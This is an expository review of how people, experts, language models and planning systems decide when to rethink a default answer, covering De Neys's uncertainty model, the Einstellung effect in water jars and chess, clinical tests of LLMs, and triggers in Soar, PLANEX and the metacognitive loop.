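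Step 2 is the most open to challenge. A trigger could cast doubt on the quick answer without access to the correct one, by using some other clue, such as how slowly the quick answer came to mind. Newman and Thompson (2023) make a related objection in *Not feeling right about uncertainty monitoring*. They point out that the feeling of rightness does not depend on whether an answer is correct, so it works without any assumption about which system can produce which answers.

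Other commentators proposed that people start deliberating whenever they experience disfluency, a lack of ease in processing. De Neys replied that this doesn't answer the main question of what causes the disfluency. When the Jo problem feels harder than its control version, he thinks the cause is a second quick answer competing with the first.

This is a good reply for problems that contain a conflict, but disfluency can have other causes. An answer may come slowly because the person has hardly practised it, even when there is no rival answer. De Neys's model allows for this.

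### Uncertainty as a threshold signal

In the model, each quick answer has a strength between 0 and 1. Strength depends mainly on practice. Adults learned fractions at school, for instance, so the ratios in the marble problem can give them a quick sense that the small tray is better. The number of red marbles meanwhile suggests the large one. The Stroop model multiplies the activations of two competing responses, whereas De Neys measures how close their strengths are:

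U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

U is uncertainty, and I₁ and I₂ are the strengths of the two intuitions. Deliberation starts when U reaches a threshold. De Neys also suggests a possible refinement, multiplying the result by both strengths so that a conflict between strong intuitions produces a higher U than one between weak ones. The table uses invented strengths to show how the two formulas behave.

| What comes to mind | I₁ | I₂ | U, basic formula | U, weighted by strength |
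|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strong answer | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| A strong answer and a weaker rival | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Two strong answers | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Two faint answers | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The basic formula gives two faint hunches the same uncertainty as two powerful ones. De Neys offers the weighted formula, as speculation, to fix this. But it gives zero uncertainty when nothing comes to mind, so without a separate rule for that case, deliberation would never start on a completely new problem, where people need it most.

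Deliberation then changes the strengths, and it stops when uncertainty falls below the threshold. Suppose that "man" has a strength of 0.8, "woman" has 0.7 and the threshold is 0.6. Uncertainty is 0.9, so the person starts to think. If thinking weakens "woman" to 0.3, uncertainty drops to 0.5 and deliberation ends with the wrong answer more secure. *What makes us think?* (Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2015) similarly allows for deliberation that only finds reasons for the first answer.

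Thinking can also raise uncertainty, for example when someone looks for a justification for the stronger answer and can't find one. De Neys suggests that people may eventually stop looking because of the value of doing something else, though he hasn't built this into the model.

The first row of the table is a problem in unfamiliar situations, because one strong answer produces little uncertainty whether or not it is correct. De Neys acknowledges that people will sometimes fail to deliberate because the correct intuition is too weak to compete. He also accepts that in unfamiliar domains, where people have had no chance to practise the correct response, only deliberation can produce it. By his own argument, people then have no reliable internal trigger for deliberation unless no answer comes to mind. His theory therefore predicts the same miss as the Stroop model when a changed situation brings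 to mind only an old, well-practised answer.

### Disputes about the model

Newman and Thompson think that uncertainty is too narrow a signal. Most people are sure that Edinburgh isn't the capital of Botswana, even if they have never heard of Gaborone. They have a strong feeling of wrongness, which the model doesn't represent separately. Newman and Thompson argue that strong feelings of either rightness or wrongness can call for action.

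De Neys replied that an answer that feels wrong simply has low strength, which raises uncertainty and starts deliberation, as when someone knows that the capital of Australia isn't Sydney and tries to remember what it is. This explanation is simple, but it gives "I have no idea" and "that is definitely wrong" the same score. De Neys says he would change his mind if experiments showed that these two feelings differ in how they affect how long people rethink or whether they change their answers.

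Simon Handley and other critics raise a more serious doubt about the correct intuitions. They suggest that people may be right for the wrong reasons, because they are responding to superficial features that often go along with valid arguments, such as whether the premises repeat certain information. De Neys thinks it unlikely that people have picked up accidental cues like this in so many different areas. He believes repeated exposure to the correct principle has made at least part of it automatic, but he also says that there is little direct evidence for this kind of learning and that the question is still open.

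If the second intuition depends on a surface feature, the conflict signal will work as a trigger for deliberation only where that feature still goes along with the correct answer.

Researchers also disagree about whether intuition and deliberation are different processes. In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) asked 128 people to make 60 choices between two imaginary stocks. For each choice, a table listed four experts' predictions and how often each expert had been right before. About half of the participants were told to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and the others were told to reflect and take their time.

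The reflective group took an average of 9.2 seconds per choice and chose the statistically better stock 91% of the time, compared with 5.6 seconds and 87% for the intuitive group. Forst and Glöckner then compared several models of how each person might decide. One was a network in which the experts' predictions and the two options strengthen or inhibit one another until the network settles. The others were step-by-step rules, such as following the most accurate expert who prefers one stock to the other.

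The network was the best match for 59% of participants, and the mix of strategies did not differ significantly between the groups. Its predictions of choices, decision times and confidence were more accurate in the reflective group. They should have been less accurate there if deliberation meant switching to step-by-step rules.

This suggests that, at least on this task, people who think harder use the same process as people who rely on intuition, but with different settings. The task may have favoured that result, because all the evidence was on the screen and nobody had to think of a new option. The "intuitive" group also spent more than five seconds on each choice, which is slow for a gut reaction.

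Mike Oaksford makes a similar case about the bat and ball in a commentary on De Neys's article. Subtracting the $1 difference from the $1.10 total leaves 10 cents, which is twice the price of the ball. The answer "10 cents" could therefore come from an unfinished calculation rather than from a separate intuitive system. When people get a second guess, they tend to guess below 10 cents.

Something must still trigger deliberation. Forst and Glöckner propose that extra effort begins when the pattern of evidence isn't coherent enough, which is again a signal crossing a threshold. Their experiment doesn't test this, because the instructions made people deliberate. De Neys says his argument applies equally to theories with one process or two.

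### What the feeling tracks

Speed is the best-supported cue behind the feeling of rightness. In *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency as metacognitive cues*, Thompson, Prowse Turner and colleagues found that the speed of the first answer reliably predicted the feeling, both on base-rate problems and on "if–then" inferences. The measured time includes both thinking of the answer and entering it, which left some doubt about which part mattered. In *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023) varied how long it took to enter the answer. In two experiments, this affected neither the feeling nor the amount of reflection, so the feeling seems to depend on how quickly the answer comes to mind.

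Speed is often a sensible cue for confidence. In Forst and Glöckner's experiment, people were quicker and more confident when one stock was clearly better. Across the 60 choices, average decision time and average confidence had a correlation of −0.71.

But an answer can come easily for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *Feelings of error in reasoning* (2014) suggests that people may feel strongly that their biased answers are correct because those answers came easily. That would explain why so few people check "10 cents". Confidence also doesn't always rise with accuracy. In the stock experiment, the reflective group chose better than the intuitive group but was no more confident.

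Familiarity should have the same effect as ease, because in De Neys's model, practice strengthens an intuition whether or not it suits the present case. A response that was right for years can therefore still feel right after conditions change, until outside information contradicts it. In De Neys's example, people hear that a new colleague is named Sue. Most will expect a woman and have no reason to reconsider until somebody mentions that Sue is a man.

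## Expert intuition and the failure to notice change

Years of practice give experts quick answers that feel right, and in many jobs they usually are. Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman, psychologists who had spent their careers on opposite sides of this subject, eventually worked together to study when such answers can be trusted. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under time pressure. Kahneman had studied errors of intuition, beginning with his own. As a young army psychologist in Israel, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he continued to feel just as sure of them.

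### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, treat skilled intuition as a form of recognition. A cue in the situation brings stored knowledge to mind, and that knowledge supplies the answer. This requires an environment with valid cues, meaning observable signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. The person also needs a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

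Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests did, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers who questioned them closely found cues that were missing from the medical literature, including a few that were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Stock traders don't have valid cues to learn, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. A burning skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding may well give warning signs, but firefighters have never had the opportunity to learn them.

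People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, so he spread the disease to the patients he suspected and his hunches kept coming true.

Confidence, like the feeling of rightness, can be strong when an intuition is wrong. Intuitions from skill and from crude rules of thumb both arrive as a single answer, with nothing to mark their source. Kahneman and Klein add that confidence often depends on how well the available information fits together, so several weak clues that repeat one another can make someone very sure. They advise judging an intuition by the environment and the person's history of learning it rather than by confidence, which an outsider can do as well as the expert.

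Expertise also tends to be uneven. Auditors may be good at judging accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud, and neither they nor anyone else can easily see where the skill ends.

Kahneman and Klein still disagreed about how often intuition fails and felt differently about replacing human judgement with formulas. When organisations resist formal methods, Kahneman usually sees an obstacle to overcome, whereas Klein sees a reason to doubt the methods. Klein had in mind experts who notice when a case is odd and know when to call someone else, while Kahneman had in mind experts who carry their confidence from tasks they have mastered to tasks they haven't.

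Both descriptions can be true, because noticing an odd case and judging one's own intuition are different skills. Experts spend years learning the patterns in their field, which helps them notice when a case breaks one. To judge their intuitions, they would have to recognize patterns in their own minds, and Kahneman and Klein think even experts have little skill at that. If so, an expert's sense that a situation is unusual should be a better trigger for deliberation than how confident the expert feels.

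### Recognition-primed decisions

Klein's model of how experts decide grew out of interviews with fire commanders in the 1980s. The commanders usually considered just one option, though he and his colleagues had expected them to save time by comparing only two. A commander recognises the kind of fire, and a plausible action comes to mind. The commander then imagines carrying it out in this particular building, and goes ahead if it seems to work. If the action has a flaw, the commander adjusts it, and moves on to the next most plausible action only if that fails. Klein called this a recognition-primed decision. The action that first comes to mind is a default, which the commander tests by deliberating briefly.

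People who recognise a situation also expect it to develop in a certain way, and they look again when it doesn't. In his 1998 book *Sources of Power*, Klein describes a lieutenant whose crew sprayed water on what seemed to be an ordinary kitchen fire. The fire didn't respond as it should have, the living room was too hot, and the fire was too quiet for that much heat. He couldn't say what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out. The main fire was in the basement directly beneath them, and the floor collapsed soon afterwards.

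The lieutenant could doubt his first answer without knowing the right one, which avoids De Neys's problem of how anyone can detect a conflict before the correct answer is available. But he needed an expectation precise enough for events to contradict, and they had to contradict it before the floor collapsed.

### When valid cues stop being valid

We can also use Kahneman and Klein's conditions to define a changed environment as one where the cues were valid when the expert learned them but no longer are. In the skyscraper case, the firefighters had never learned the relevant cues. Here the expert did everything right, and the resulting confidence was justified at the time. The expert still recognizes the cues as before, and so remains confident after they have stopped being valid.

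Kahneman and Klein recommend replacing a person with a formula only if changing conditions are unlikely to make the formula obsolete, and they want people to keep watching for such changes. They also note that people become less vigilant once a formula is in use. A learned intuition can also become obsolete when conditions change, and there may be nobody watching for this except the person who has the intuition.

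### Luchins's water jars

Changes of this kind are hard to study in real careers, but an experiment can reproduce them on a small scale in minutes. The psychologist Abraham Luchins did this in 1942. He called the result, in which a familiar method comes to mind and blocks a better one, the *Einstellung* effect, from a German word for a mental set.

In one experiment, volunteers had to measure out an amount of water using three jars. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) gives an example with jars of 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour from it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice. The first five problems all had this solution. The same method worked for the next two, but they also had a shortcut. With jars of 15, 39 and 3 units and a target of 18, for example, volunteers could simply add 15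 and 3.

*Inflexibility of Experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that more than 80% of people in Luchins's water-jar experiment missed the shortcut and kept using the long method they had learned on five introductory problems. This is understandable, because the long method still gave the right amount. But Luchins then set a problem that only the short method could solve, and 64% failed it, compared with 5% of a group that had skipped the introductory problems. Many people said that it had no solution. Their usual method had visibly failed, which gave them a clear reason to think again, but thinking again often didn't lead them to the short method.

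When Luchins told people "Don't be blind", more than half found the shortcut, according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022). Crooks and McNeil later found that more practice with the old method hurt performance (*Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*), although Luchins had reported no such effect.

### Familiar solutions in chess

Solving five jar problems does not make anyone an expert, so Bilalić and colleagues studied chess players, whose ratings measure their skill precisely. They showed strong players a position and asked for the quickest way to win, with no time limit. A "smothered mate", a sequence that every good player knows, won in five moves, but a less familiar sequence won in three. Players who missed the shorter win then saw the same position with one piece moved, so that the smothered mate no longer worked. Weaker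 players saw only this second version.

The table shows how many found the three-move win. The last column gives the average prediction of how each group would do, made by 12 other experts who had seen both solutions.

| Players | Skill (standard deviations above average) | Familiar solution available | Familiar solution removed | Predicted by other experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Masters | 5 | 50% | 100% | 86% |
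| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% | 74% |
| Candidate Masters | 3 | 0% | 100% | 59% |
| Class A | 2 | Not tested | 63% | – |
| Class B | 1 | Not tested | 13% | – |
| Class C | 0 | Not tested | 0% | – |

The familiar solution made strong players perform only as well as players about three standard deviations below them, whom they would almost never lose to. The groups were small (the 18% represents two Masters), but weaker experts also missed the better solution more often in a second experiment, which used other positions and the more natural instruction to find the best move. Experts who knew about the trap still greatly underestimated how many of their peers would fall into it.

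All the players in the first experiment spotted the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter solution. Those who didn't find one didn't give up noticeably sooner than those who did. Most groups searched for 7 to 10 seconds.

*The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) describes how the researchers tracked the eye movements of new groups of Candidate Masters to find out what happened during the search. Players with both solutions available said they were looking for a shorter one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the smothered mate. They spent little time on the squares they needed for the quicker win. None of them found it, while everyone in the group whose position had no smothered mate did.

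The trigger had worked in this case, because the players had doubted that their first answer was the best and started to deliberate. But the default still directed their attention, so they mostly gathered more information about the solution they already had. Gaze is only an indirect measure of thought, since a player can look at one square while thinking about another. But the effect also persisted in their performance. Players who had already seen the position with both solutions took an average of 78 seconds to solve the version with only one, compared with 37 seconds for similar players who had not seen the earlier position.

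People abandon a default more easily when it is plainly bad. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested positions where the familiar move was a blunder. All the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and they gradually looked away from it. Klein's model would predict this. A player who imagines a move playing out will notice if it loses a piece, but will find no fault with a smothered mate, because it does win. When a default still works, only less well than something else, the person has no failed expectation to notice.

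### Experts who do switch

The strongest players in the first experiment, the grandmasters, all found the three-move win, after a median of 7 seconds. They too saw the smothered mate first, so they hadn't simply replaced one default with a better one. Bilalić and colleagues think they remembered the quicker solution well enough to recall it during a short second look. On this evidence, greater expertise makes people more flexible.

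Grandmasters also seem to know when to take that second look. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, criticise Klein's model for underrating deliberation. They compared games by 20 grandmasters at about three minutes a move with the same players' games at 7.5 seconds a move. The average loss from inferior moves was the equivalent of 0.20 pawns per move in the slow games and 0.38 in the fast ones. If the players had relied almost entirely on intuition, the time limit should have made little difference.

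They then examined 11 world championship matches. When the champions had plenty of time left but still moved in under a minute, they made relatively few errors. Their fast moves were worse when fewer than five minutes remained before a deadline. The players could apparently tell which positions needed thought, but could act on this only when they had enough time. In an earlier laboratory study that Vidulich and Tsang review, strong players kept the first move they mentioned 73% of the time in easy positions but only 22% of the time in hard ones.

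Surgeons describe something similar. *Slowing down when you should* (2007), a review of medical expertise by Carol-anne Moulton and colleagues, argued that knowing when to move from automatic to effortful work is an essential part of being an expert. For *Slowing down to Stay out of Trouble in the Operating Room* (2010), Moulton, Regehr and colleagues then interviewed 28 surgeons and watched five of them operate for 147 hours. They saw four kinds of slowing down, ranging from stopping the operation altogether to carrying on while concentrating on some minor detail. They also identified "drifting", when a surgeon stayed in automatic mode although more care was needed, which led to errors or near misses.

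*The process of slowing down in clinical reasoning during ultrasound consultations* reports that most of the moments when radiologists slowed down followed something unplanned. An image contained something surprising or lacked something the radiologist had expected to see, or the patient made an unexpected remark. A failed expectation of this kind saved the lieutenant's crew.

Such studies show that the trigger exists, but can't show how reliable it is. Observers can count the times a surgeon slows down, but unless something goes wrong, it is much harder for them to count the times a surgeon should have slowed down and didn't.

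### Cognitive entrenchment

In 2010, the management scholar Erik Dane argued that as experts' knowledge of their field becomes more stable, they find it harder to adapt to new conditions or come up with unusual ideas. He called a high degree of this stability *cognitive entrenchment*. He expected less of it among experts who work in fast-changing conditions or give some of their attention to things outside their field. His article is theoretical and doesn't establish how large the effect is.

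The grandmasters faced a different sort of problem, so they only seem to contradict him. The rules of chess had not changed, and the better solution was already part of what they knew. Kahneman and Klein single out chess as one of the few activities in which a master never meets a truly new challenge.

An experiment on bridge is closer to what Dane had in mind. Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg changed the rules of the game and had experts and novices play against a computer. The experts still played better overall, but deep changes to the game's structure disrupted them more than they disrupted the novices. Bilalić and colleagues object that new rules make a new game, in which a bridge expert is no longer an expert. That is a fair objection to the claim that expertise makes people rigid within their own field, but an expert whose field has just changed is in the same position as those bridge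 players.

So the two bodies of evidence mostly concern different situations. Deeper expertise helps when the right response is a rarer part of the same skill. When the right response lies outside the skill, the evidence tends to support Dane's view, though there is much less of it.

### The same trap for language models

Language models learn from text in which certain phrases usually follow certain others, so they might make the same mistake. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 100 new medical questions. In one, a patient on blood-thinning drugs becomes less alert. That normally suggests bleeding in the brain and calls for a head scan. But this patient was born without a brain, so a brain bleed is impossible, and the correct answer is to gather more information.

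Five physicians averaged 66% on the questions. The best models scored between 48% and 52%, even with prompts to reason step by step. One of them, OpenAI's o1, recommended rechecking a patient's blood pressure on the forehead, which is impossible.

A year later, some of the same researchers tested newer models (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026, *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*). Claude Opus 4.1 scored 75%, and its score and those of three other models did not differ significantly from the physicians'. That comparison is rough because there were only five physicians. The questions are also public, so some may have been in the newer models' training data. Even so, the improvement is large, and the newer models' written reasoning often identified the fact that ruled out the usual answer.

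Both studies ran each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days, and treated agreement between the answers as confidence, rather than asking the models to state it. By this measure the 2025 models were overconfident, especially the smaller ones. Calibration had improved by 2026, but some confident errors remained. On the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, Claude Opus 4.1 was reliably right on 11 and reliably wrong on five. A trigger based on disagreement between runs could easily miss those five.

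Subtler changes still misled the models of 2025. For *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. Each pair had an original case and a copy whose key evidence had been changed to point to a different disease. The main measure was how often a model that had diagnosed the original correctly repeated that diagnosis for the altered copy. GPT-5 did so 52% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 61% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 43%. Larger models were no more resistant to this error than smaller ones.

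These figures need some care because the researchers chose originals in which the two leading diagnoses were almost equally probable, and GPT-5 got only 54% of them right. Some of its correct answers may have been lucky, and a case that close is not a very strong lure. The contrast with the 100 questions still makes sense, because a model that starts to reason is more likely to notice a missing brain than one changed symptom among many. Like the chess players, GPT-5 deliberated without examining the evidence that mattered. In more than 35% of its errors it never mentioned the decisive symptom, and in others it mentioned the symptom but explained it away.

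Chen and colleagues tried to break this link between the first guess and the search for evidence. Their system has a model suggest likely diagnoses and, separately, write a neutral summary of the patient's symptoms. It then checks each diagnosis against the summary and looks for expected symptoms that are missing. With the same underlying model, the rate of repeated diagnoses fell from 43% to 38%, and to 34% when the system could also draw on lessons from practice cases, which the researchers had built in the same way as the test.

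## Impasses and failed expectations in planning systems

Feelings of rightness and confidence scores are estimates of how good an answer is, and they can stay high after conditions change. Designers of planning programs have used two triggers for deliberation that don't need such an estimate. An *impasse* occurs when the system can't determine what to do next, and a *failed expectation* is a mismatch between a plan's predictions and what happened. The lieutenant in the kitchen fire responded to a failed expectation when the water didn't have its usual effect.

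### Soar's decision cycle

The best-known design built around impasses is Soar, a system for building AI agents that dates from the early 1980s. Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987), in *SOAR*, describe a program whose long-term knowledge consists entirely of if–then rules. The rules don't choose actions by themselves. They propose options and add preferences about them, such as "A is better than B" or "reject C". Each decision then goes through the same steps:

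1. Every rule that matches the current situation fires, and all of them fire in parallel. The facts they add may make other rules match, so this continues until no rule has anything left to add.
2. A fixed procedure compares the preferences. If they settle the choice, Soar makes it and starts the next cycle.
3. If they don't, Soar has reached an impasse and creates a subgoal to resolve it.

Running the rules again would not help, because they have already produced all the results they can. Soar uses the subgoal to search for the missing knowledge, and the kind of impasse indicates what to look for.

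| Impasse | When it occurs | What usually resolves it |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | Several options remain and no preference separates them | A reason to prefer one |
| Conflict | Preferences contradict each other, as when A is better than B and B is better than A | A reason to reject one |
| No-change | Nothing moves forward, for example because no rule can carry out the chosen action | A way to carry it out, often in smaller steps |
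| Rejection | The rules have rejected the current choice and nothing else is available | Giving up the earlier choice that led here |

Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, reduces impasses to three types: no proposed action, a tie or conflict between actions, and a selected action that Soar can't complete. The review *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) calls them typed impasses. Unlike a low confidence score, the type of impasse helps identify what knowledge is missing.

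Soar reaches a tie impasse only if no rule has settled how two options compare. If the rules state that the options are equally good, Soar picks one at random and continues. De Neys's basic formula would give maximum uncertainty in both cases.

### A blocks-world example

Suppose a simulated robot has to pick up block A, but block B is on top of it. The table has two free spots, one near and one far. The rules propose moving B to either spot, but no rule ranks one above the other, so the two moves tie.

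In the subgoal, Soar can fall back on a general method called look-ahead. It simulates each move and scores the outcome, in this case by how long the move takes. Moving B to the near spot is quicker, so Soar adds the preference "near is better than far". This breaks the tie and ends the subgoal, and the robot moves B to the near spot.

The subgoal could have led to another tie, over which move to simulate first, and then another over how to settle that. Here too, a response installed beforehand stops the regress. Laird and colleagues gave Soar a rule that lets it simulate the moves in any order. The rule is one of 52 general-purpose rules that come with the program. Without them or other relevant knowledge, Soar can fall into an endless series of impasses.

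When the subgoal ends, Soar learns from it by *chunking*. It traces the result back through the rules that produced it to find which facts about the original situation those rules depended on. These facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the result becomes its action. Soar also replaces the particular blocks with variables. In the example, the new rule might be "if a block is in the way and two spots are free, prefer the nearer one". The rule doesn't include the blocks' colour because no step of the reasoning used it.

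The next time a block is in the way, this rule fires in the first step of the cycle and no tie occurs, so the result of the earlier deliberation is now the default response. Laird and colleagues point out that with enough such rules, the system has an efficient procedure for the task and no longer needs to search.

### When a learned rule removes the impasse

Now suppose the robot has to build a tower on the near spot. If it puts B there, it will have to move B again. If the robot reached a tie, it could discover this by simulating the whole task, but the learned rule already makes it prefer the near spot, so it reaches no tie and runs no simulation. The rule has no condition about towers because there was no tower when Soar learned it.

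Laird and colleagues listed recovery from over-general rules among the abilities Soar still lacked in 1987. Laird reports that a newer version of chunking guarantees rules that are correct relative to the reasoning in the subgoal and no more general than that reasoning supports. This removes one source of error, but a rule that matches the reasoning can still be wrong if the reasoning relied on something that later changes.

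Tambe and Rosenbloom (1993), in *On Masking Effect*, studied the problem in a simulated world of walls, where one agent tries to reach a destination while another tries to catch it. After spotting its pursuer, the first agent planned a route to a hiding place behind a wall and stored the plan as rules. In a later, similar encounter, it followed those rules to the corresponding hiding place, although another was closer. The agent hid successfully but lost time. Without the rules, it would have worked out the better route.

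Tambe and Rosenbloom identify this with the *Einstellung* effect that Luchins found in his water-jar experiments. They also explain why the usual remedy doesn't work. Many learning systems correct an over-general rule after it causes a failure, but this agent still reached safety, only more slowly, so nothing prompted it to revise the rule.

Another remedy would be to list in each rule all the circumstances in which it gives poor results. For a long route, that would mean working out every position from which the pursuer could intercept the agent. This takes a lot of computation, and a rule with so many conditions is slow to match.

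Tambe and Rosenbloom instead attach a rough warning to the rule. If the agent planned a route without knowing where its pursuer was, the warning appears whenever it does know the pursuer's location. The agent can then plan again, or use the old route if it is in a hurry. Some warnings are false alarms, since the pursuer may be nowhere near the route. The method also works only for assumptions the system has recorded or changes it can detect.

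In *CogRec* (2025), a Soar agent that makes recommendations sends a description of the impasse to a language model when its own rules can't settle a decision. Chunking then turns the answer into a permanent rule, so the agent doesn't have to query the model again. But if the answer is bad, the new rule can prevent the impasse that would have led to another query. Laird's version of Soar doesn't form chunks from decisions based on numerical preferences, because the same situation might produce a different decision next time. CogRec does form chunks from a language model's answers, although these can also vary for the same question.

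### Checking a plan with PLANEX

Even when an over-general rule prevents an impasse, the plan can still fail when it is carried out. Robot researchers faced this problem early because wheels slip, sensors make errors and people move things. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, introduced PLANEX, a program that supervised a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) described a later version in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*.

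A separate program, STRIPS, made the plans. For each action, it had a list of the facts that must hold beforehand and the facts the action makes true or false. A *triangle table* then recorded which facts each step of the plan needed, and whether they came from the starting situation or from an earlier step.

PLANEX used the table to find the *kernel* of each step. The kernel is the set of facts that must be true before that step for the rest of the plan to work, except those that the remaining steps will make true. In one of Fikes and colleagues' examples, a robot has to bring a box from the next room into room 1. It plans to go to the box and then push it through the door.

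| Point in the plan | What must be true now | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A box is in room 1 | Stops |
| Step 2 | The robot is in the same room as the box, and a door leads from there to room 1 | Pushes the box into room 1 |
| Step 1 | A door leads from the robot's room to the box's room, and another or the same door leads from there to room 1 | Goes to the box |
| None of these | For example, someone has moved the box to a room with no door to room 1 | Asks STRIPS for a new plan |

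PLANEX checks these rows from the top after every action and uses the first one that is true. If somebody else has already brought the box, the robot stops. If a push fails to move the box, the robot pushes again. It deliberates only when no row is true, meaning no remaining part of the plan can be expected to reach the goal.

This is a good test because it ignores surprises that don't affect the plan. If a chair is in an unexpected place, the system should reconsider its plan only if a later step depends on where the chair is. Fikes and colleagues considered making a new plan after every step, which would avoid many of these problems, but judged that it would take too much computation.

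PLANEX's test for replanning has two weaknesses. It checks facts against the robot's internal model of the world, so a change that the sensors miss can't trigger a new plan. It also checks whether the next step is possible but not whether recent attempts have achieved anything, so a robot relying on this test alone would keep repeating a failed push.

### The metacognitive loop

In a desert race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, a driverless vehicle kept trying to drive through a fence it couldn't see. Anderson and Perlis (2005), in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*, use this case to argue that machines should have general expectations about their own performance, such as "I should be moving forward", as well as about particular actions.

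Their design, the *metacognitive loop*, has three stages:

- **Note.** The system records what it expects and what it observes. If it expects to see a colleague at noon and doesn't, the two records contradict each other, and a simple rule detects the contradiction.
- **Assess.** It compares the problem with a list of known types, such as a missed appointment.
- **Guide.** It chooses a response from a second list, such as phoning the colleague, and monitors whether this works. If the problem matches no known type, it can ask for help, try things at random, postpone the task, give up or ignore the problem.

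Anderson and Perlis want the loop to be quick and shallow so that it doesn't cause further delay. If it spends too long on a problem, the lack of progress counts as a new anomaly, and the system must decide to drop the task, postpone it or get help.

One reported test used reinforcement learners, programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. Each program moved around a grid of 64 squares with rewards in two opposite corners. After 10,000 moves, enough to learn a good but imperfect routine, the researchers abruptly changed the value of the rewards. The bigger the change, the worse the ordinary programs did afterwards.

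A simple version of the loop tracked the average reward per move, the time between rewards and the reward in each square. It relearned everything once its expectations had failed three times. This version did better than ordinary learning after large changes. A more sophisticated version could also do nothing or make a small adjustment, such as exploring more for a while. It did best overall, but did less well after medium-sized changes.

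The worked example at the start of the report shows why it makes sense to wait for more than one failure. In the changed situation, the default is right 30% of the time, and using it loses 0.5 per decision compared with deliberating. If each failure is immediately visible, a trigger set to three failures takes about 4.3 decisions on average to fire and loses about 2.1. Always using the default would lose 50 if the change lasted for 100 decisions.

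But the default also fails 5% of the time in familiar conditions. A trigger set off by every third failure would fire about once every 60 decisions even when nothing had changed, and one set off by every failure would fire about once every 20. A better trigger compares the recent failure rate with the usual one, which is roughly what tracking average reward does.

All this works only if the system can observe its failures. The programs in the grid received their reward as soon as they reached it. A system that learns the result of a decision months later, or never learns it, can't use the same method.

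### Replanning and changing the goal

A failed expectation may mean that the goal should change too. In *goal-driven autonomy*, an agent compares its observations with the expectations of its plan, tries to explain any difference, and uses the explanation to decide whether to adopt a new goal. It then decides how any new goal fits with its existing goals. *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Cognitive Architecture* gives the example of a business that suffers fires. A purely reactive system would put out each fire, while a goal-driven one would also consider what the fires mean for the business's future and deal with the underlying threat.

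*Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) presents an agent of this kind, called ARTUE, and tests it in a US Navy training simulation. The paper reports that ARTUE performed well and that each of its main components contributed to the result. This is evidence that an agent can benefit from explaining a surprise and reconsidering its goal as well as replanning. However, the designers wrote the rules for forming new goals in advance, so ARTUE could respond to an unexpected event only with the kinds of goal they had foreseen.

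Agents based on language models have adopted similar triggers. SwiftSage, a 2023 agent for science tasks in a text-based game, used a small trained model by default. It called a large language model when the small one proposed an invalid action, when five steps in a row brought no reward, when something unexpected happened, or before a critical step such as giving a final answer. It outscored several agents that used a large model throughout. But its small model had been trained on demonstrations of these tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how much the triggers contributed. Bailo's Doom agent also has triggers for lack of progress.

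Robots can also use language models to replan. Inner Monologue (2022) gave the planning model reports on whether each action had succeeded. In DoReMi (2023), a language model also wrote conditions that should hold during an action, such as the robot still having the box in its grip. A model that interprets images checked for violations while the robot was moving. These conditions serve much the same purpose as PLANEX's kernels, but a programmer doesn't have to define every fact in advance. However, the check depends on a learned model, which may misread an unfamiliar scene.

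### Success at the wrong task

A planning system that relies on failed expectations to detect mistakes will miss any mistake that produces the outcome it expected. Fikes and colleagues gave their robot the goal of having some box in room 1. Suppose the person who set the task wanted the box containing their lunch, and the robot fetches one full of old cables. Every step works and the final check confirms that a box is in room 1, so PLANEX, the program that executes the plan, stops. The check can't reveal the mistake because it uses the same description of the goal as the plan.

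Adding more checks for failed expectations doesn't help when the wrong behaviour meets those expectations. A reinforcement learner that expects a certain amount of reward will detect no problem if the wrong behaviour earns that amount. Goal-driven autonomy can revise a goal, but only after detecting a discrepancy between what was expected and what happened, and in this case there is none.

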